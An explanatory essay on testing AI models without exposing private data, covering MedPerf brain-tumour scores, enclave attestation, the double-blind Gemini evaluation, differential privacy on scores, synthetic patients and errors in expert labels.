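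The main score measures how well the model's outline of a tumour matches an expert's. It is twice the area that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Two experts typically score about 0.83 against each other. The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions but lower at some. The model also failed badly on individual patients, even at institutions that had supplied some of its training scans. In one case, it missed a small patch of tumour separate from the main one.

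*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a starker example from this line of research, in which a model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another. Mitchell doesn't name the study or define accuracy, so these figures aren't comparable with the outline scores, but they illustrate why a local test is useful. Their average, 79%, would mislead both institutions, and the second would have good reason to pay for a test that kept it from relying on the first one's result. A hospital gets this benefit even if it doesn't care about helping other hospitals.

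Setting up the software across the sites took several weeks, while running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a reference computer with one graphics processor, so computing power was not the main constraint. The organisers had to use emails, video calls and error logs to fix problems on computers they couldn't see. Five institutions managed to run only some of the models, and a small hospital without a spare engineer might have given up.

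In August 2026, Mitchell reported that MedPerf could run in secure enclaves on Google Cloud. Enclaves protect the developer as well as the patients, because hospital staff can't read the model's code. Hospitals can also use powerful processors that they may not own. However, the scans have to leave the hospital for a machine in Google's data centre, so the hospital has to trust the enclave to protect them.

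### How an enclave proves which code it is running

A secure enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The company that runs the data centre can't read the contents, even by removing the memory chips. But a hospital also needs to know what the software inside the enclave will do with its records.

The enclave addresses this with attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the process. During manufacture, the chip's maker burns in secret numbers that the chip uses to derive a signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip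 signs the list of hashes.

Suppose a hospital and a developer have agreed on a scoring program. The hospital sends the enclave a random number, and the enclave includes that number in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The hospital sends the records only if the signature is valid and the hashes in the report match those of the agreed software. The hospital or someone it trusts can calculate the expected hashes independently by building the software from its public source code.

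Attestation proves that the enclave is running the agreed program, but not that the program is safe. A program that emails the records to the developer would still pass attestation if it were the agreed one. Someone therefore has to read the code first, which is difficult when the developer considers parts of it secret.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, for example, but not one that opens an internet connection. The other side could then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't send anything out, without knowing exactly how the model works.

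### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that let the two sides approve and run the test.

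The tests used two sets of prompts. One set, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that checks whether chatbots give harmful answers about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit that researches how to audit AI, ran the test with these prompts and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

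Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts went into the same enclave through encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which both sides check the attestation and approve the code before anything runs, and the enclave shuts down afterwards. OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the answers.

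*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial, in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the procedure with public assets instead of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

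| | Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | Gemini test, 2026 | MedPerf in enclaves, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, weights confidential | Models that read brain scans |
| Test data | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts | Private brain scans |
| Real patients' data | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 Gemini test was an advance because both sides could have lost something valuable if it had failed. But it protected prompts and model weights, not patient records. Unlike prompts, which MLCommons could replace after a leak, a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

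A hospital would also need to handle the answers differently from AVERI, which could safely decrypt Gemini's answers because it already had the prompts. A chatbot's answer about a real patient may repeat details from the chart, so an outside evaluator who read it could learn much of what the hospital was trying to protect. The hospital could grade the answers itself, or the enclave could score them and release only the totals.

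### Trusting Google and the hardware

Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the Gemini test. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, and rewriting it to use only public functions would have been too much work for the project. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash.

The larger difficulty is that Google played several roles. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. Here the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google, which also owned the cloud and ran the service that checked the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, but a sceptical evaluator would prefer not to have to trust Google.

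One remedy is to have someone else check the attestation. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in highly regulated industries, including health care, may require this. A hospital could also insist on a cloud company with no stake in the model, although the developer might object to moving its weights there. In the Gemini test, the weights stayed on Google's cloud, so it doesn't show that a developer would accept a rival's cloud.

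Hardware can fail too. Attackers have extracted information from earlier enclaves by exploiting processor flaws, deliberately causing faults, and using side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues argue that discovering these flaws helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature. They also warn that joining many graphics processors together creates new side channels. The largest models need many processors, but the Gemini test used only one.

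A hospital can limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw by refusing to use a chip whose attestation report shows that its built-in software is out of date, and by sending 400 de-identified records instead of its whole archive. Both precautions are sensible, but neither would help those 400 patients if an attacker got in.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer might submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Attestation could also help with this problem. An enclave could record a hash of the weights it tested, but customers would still need proof that the chatbot they use has the same weights.

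### What a score can give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release some result, and a test score alone can reveal private data. Suppose a hospital offers a test in which a model judges whether each of 400 emergency patients had a heart attack. A dishonest evaluator knows that a neighbour is among them, along with the neighbour's age and time of arrival. The evaluator first submits a fake model that answers "no" for everyone, then a second that answers "yes" only for the neighbour. The difference between the two scores reveals whether the neighbour had a heart attack.

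If the second score is 0.25 percentage points higher, the neighbour had a heart attack, and if it is 0.25 points lower, the neighbour didn't. The hospital has therefore disclosed a patient's diagnosis by releasing two scores.

Karargyris and colleagues argue that scores usually contain far less information than the updates hospitals send when they train a model together. That is true of honest tests. MedPerf's committee also approves each model, which should keep out crude fakes, but a trick that is obvious in ten lines of code would be much harder to find in a large neural network.

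Differential privacy defends against this by adding random noise to the score. Take two sets of records, *A* and *B*, that differ in only one patient. The method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every possible set of results *S*,

P(result from *A* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *B* is in *S*)

When ε is 1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

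A common way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, is the largest change that one patient can make to the score, divided by ε. With 400 patients, one patient can change the accuracy by at most 1/400. For ε = 1, the scale is therefore

(1/400) / 1 = 0.0025

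That is a quarter of a percentage point. About 95% of the time, the published score will be within 0.75 points of the true one. This error is small compared with the uncertainty from testing on only 400 patients. If a model gets 90% of them right, the ordinary margin of error is about 2.9 points.

### Why repeated tests are expensive

The dishonest evaluator could get round the noise by submitting each fake model 100 times and averaging the scores. The random errors would mostly cancel out, revealing the neighbour's diagnosis again. To prevent this, the hospital has to set a total privacy budget for all the tests it will ever run on those patients. Under the simplest rule, the total is the sum of the separate tests' ε values.

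The table shows what happens when a hospital divides a total budget of 1 equally.

| Number of tests | ε for each test | Noise scale | 95% of scores fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.75 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 75 points |

With 100 tests, the scores are useless because a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score 50% or 130%. Mathematicians have found less wasteful ways of adding up the budget if the hospital accepts a small chance, such as one in 100,000, of a larger leak. Even then, scores from 100 tests on 400 patients would typically be off by around ten percentage points.

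This is awkward for AI safety, because developers release new versions often and evaluators want to test each one. The hospital could bring the noise for each of 100 tests back down to 0.0025 by using 40,000 patients, but it would then have 100 times as many diagnoses to check. It would be less work to limit the tests, perhaps to one for each model that the hospital is seriously thinking of buying.

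Software could enforce a limit on the number of tests. In a prototype that MLCommons built with Intel and Notre Dame, the hospital places its dataset in an enclave with rules for its use, and the system checks those rules before each test. The limit could be one of the rules, and the hospital doesn't have to run every test by hand. Software can't determine whether patients or doctors consider a purpose acceptable, though, which was the problem with Foresight.

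Noise also hides rare dangers, just as it hid obscure links from researchers who used Facebook's data. If only 20 of the 400 patients have a particular disease, one of them can change the model's accuracy on that group by 1/20. The noise scale for that group is then 0.05 even for a single test with ε = 1, so the score could easily be 10 percentage points off. A hospital may decide that the protection isn't worth the lost information, especially if it knows and trusts the evaluator. Neither Karargyris and colleagues' account of MedPerf nor the report on the Gemini test describes adding noise to scores.

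### Replacing the patients with synthetic ones

A hospital could also use its privacy budget just once, by training a generator on its real records with differential privacy. Evaluators could then run as many tests as they liked on artificial patients created by the generator. These tests would reveal nothing more about the real patients, because they would not use the real records.

However, the noise becomes a permanent part of the artificial patients and makes the generator even more likely to smooth out whatever is unusual about a patient. Without the noise, the data would be more realistic, but a generator can memorise a patient with a very rare disease and reproduce a record that somebody recognises.

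Synthetic data can also get combinations wrong. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients take a blood thinner and 10% take an antibiotic that makes the blood thinner dangerous. Doctors avoid prescribing them together, so only 0.1% of patients take both. A crude generator that copies how common each drug is, but treats the two as unrelated, will give both to 1% of its patients, ten times too many. A better generator would learn this pattern, but a hospital's records contain far more combinations of drugs, diseases and test results than any generator can learn from a few thousand patients.

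A large synthetic dataset can also give false confidence. Testers need about 30,000 real patients without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Testing on 30,000 artificial patients from a generator trained on 300 real ones provides far less assurance, because the generator has no data on problems that none of the 300 had. The artificial patients' outcomes also come from the generator, so the chatbot's score partly measures whether its answers match the generator's output.

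Synthetic data are more useful for preparing a test, and the pilots used made-up data this way. In the 2024 trial, a researcher could write and debug the evaluation code on a made-up version of the dataset before the enclave ran it on the real one. MedPerf's committees can supply made-up sample data to let developers check that their models run. Doing these checks on made-up data saves the privacy budget for tests whose results someone will use.

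### When outsiders can't see the cases

Keeping records hidden from evaluators also hides mistakes in the answers used to score the models. After the brain-tumour competition, 16 institutions were able to share test cases from 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser checked the experts' tumour outlines and found major errors in 125 cases (about 10%). Some outlines were empty, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the annotators had marked blood as tumour.

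Removing the bad cases barely changed the results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training labels contained some of the same mistakes. If so, the stable results are not reassuring, because a model that has learned to label blood as tumour will score well wherever the experts made the same mistake.

Errors in the official answers also limit what a score can mean. If a test has one right answer for each case and 10% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 90%. A model that scores 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers.

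Hospitals can find many of these errors without showing the scans to outsiders. Zenk and colleagues compared the experts' outlines with those of a strong model and ranked the cases by how well the two agreed. The fifth of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could recheck just those cases, although it would tend to miss errors that the model also makes. MLCommons has considered having a central pool of experts label the scans remotely. This would make the labels more consistent, but the experts would have to see the scans, and some hospitals joined because they would not have to share them.

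An evaluator who receives only scores also can't tell why a model failed. A score of 63% might reflect an old scanner, unusually ill patients, careless labels or a bad model. Zenk and colleagues could examine individual failures only among scans the organisers held centrally. For the other scans, privacy concerns often prevented sharing the images or the details that might have explained the result.

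The hospital's own doctors could do some of this work by sorting the failures into categories agreed on beforehand, such as "missed tumour" or "poor scan". This would take staff time, and the doctors may be reluctant to choose a category like "wrong diagnosis by this hospital". An independent inspector could visit the hospital instead, much as the American Economic Association lets a third party check research on confidential data. The inspector could also check that the hospital hadn't left out inconvenient patients, which attestation can't detect because it only proves which code ran.

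### Whether reluctant holders joined

None of these pilots reports bringing in a data holder that had previously refused to share. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had registered data for a second brain-tumour study on MedPerf by August 2024. Some may have joined only because their scans could stay on site, but others might have shared them anyway, so the total doesn't show how many institutions joined because of this approach.

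Many participants in the 2022 competition may already have been willing to share data. Eight of its 32 institutions came from the earlier competition's test set, and 16 were able to share test cases with the organisers afterwards. The remaining institutions' data might have been unavailable without a local test, but Zenk and colleagues don't say why those institutions kept their data or whether anyone had asked for it before.

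Intel makes a stronger claim about a related project with Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions trained a brain-tumour model together without pooling their scans. It says the method has great potential where datasets "would otherwise be inaccessible". Intel sells the technology, and the project didn't involve safety testing. Intel describes what the method could do but doesn't identify any institution that changed its mind.

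The Gemini test comes closest to showing that a holder allowed the use of data it had been withholding. MLCommons had never let any model process the reserve prompts before it allowed Gemini to do so inside the enclave. But MLCommons was a partner in the project and wanted it to succeed, while a sceptical hospital has no such interest. A better test would ask hospitals for their records in the ordinary way, then offer a local run or an enclave to those that refused.

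The US government may eventually produce more evidence. In March 2026, its AI testing centre, CAISI, signed an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST says the work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards and advice. The only uses it names are measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity, so tests for harm to patients may not come first. The announcement includes no results, and CAISI was not a partner in the Gemini test.
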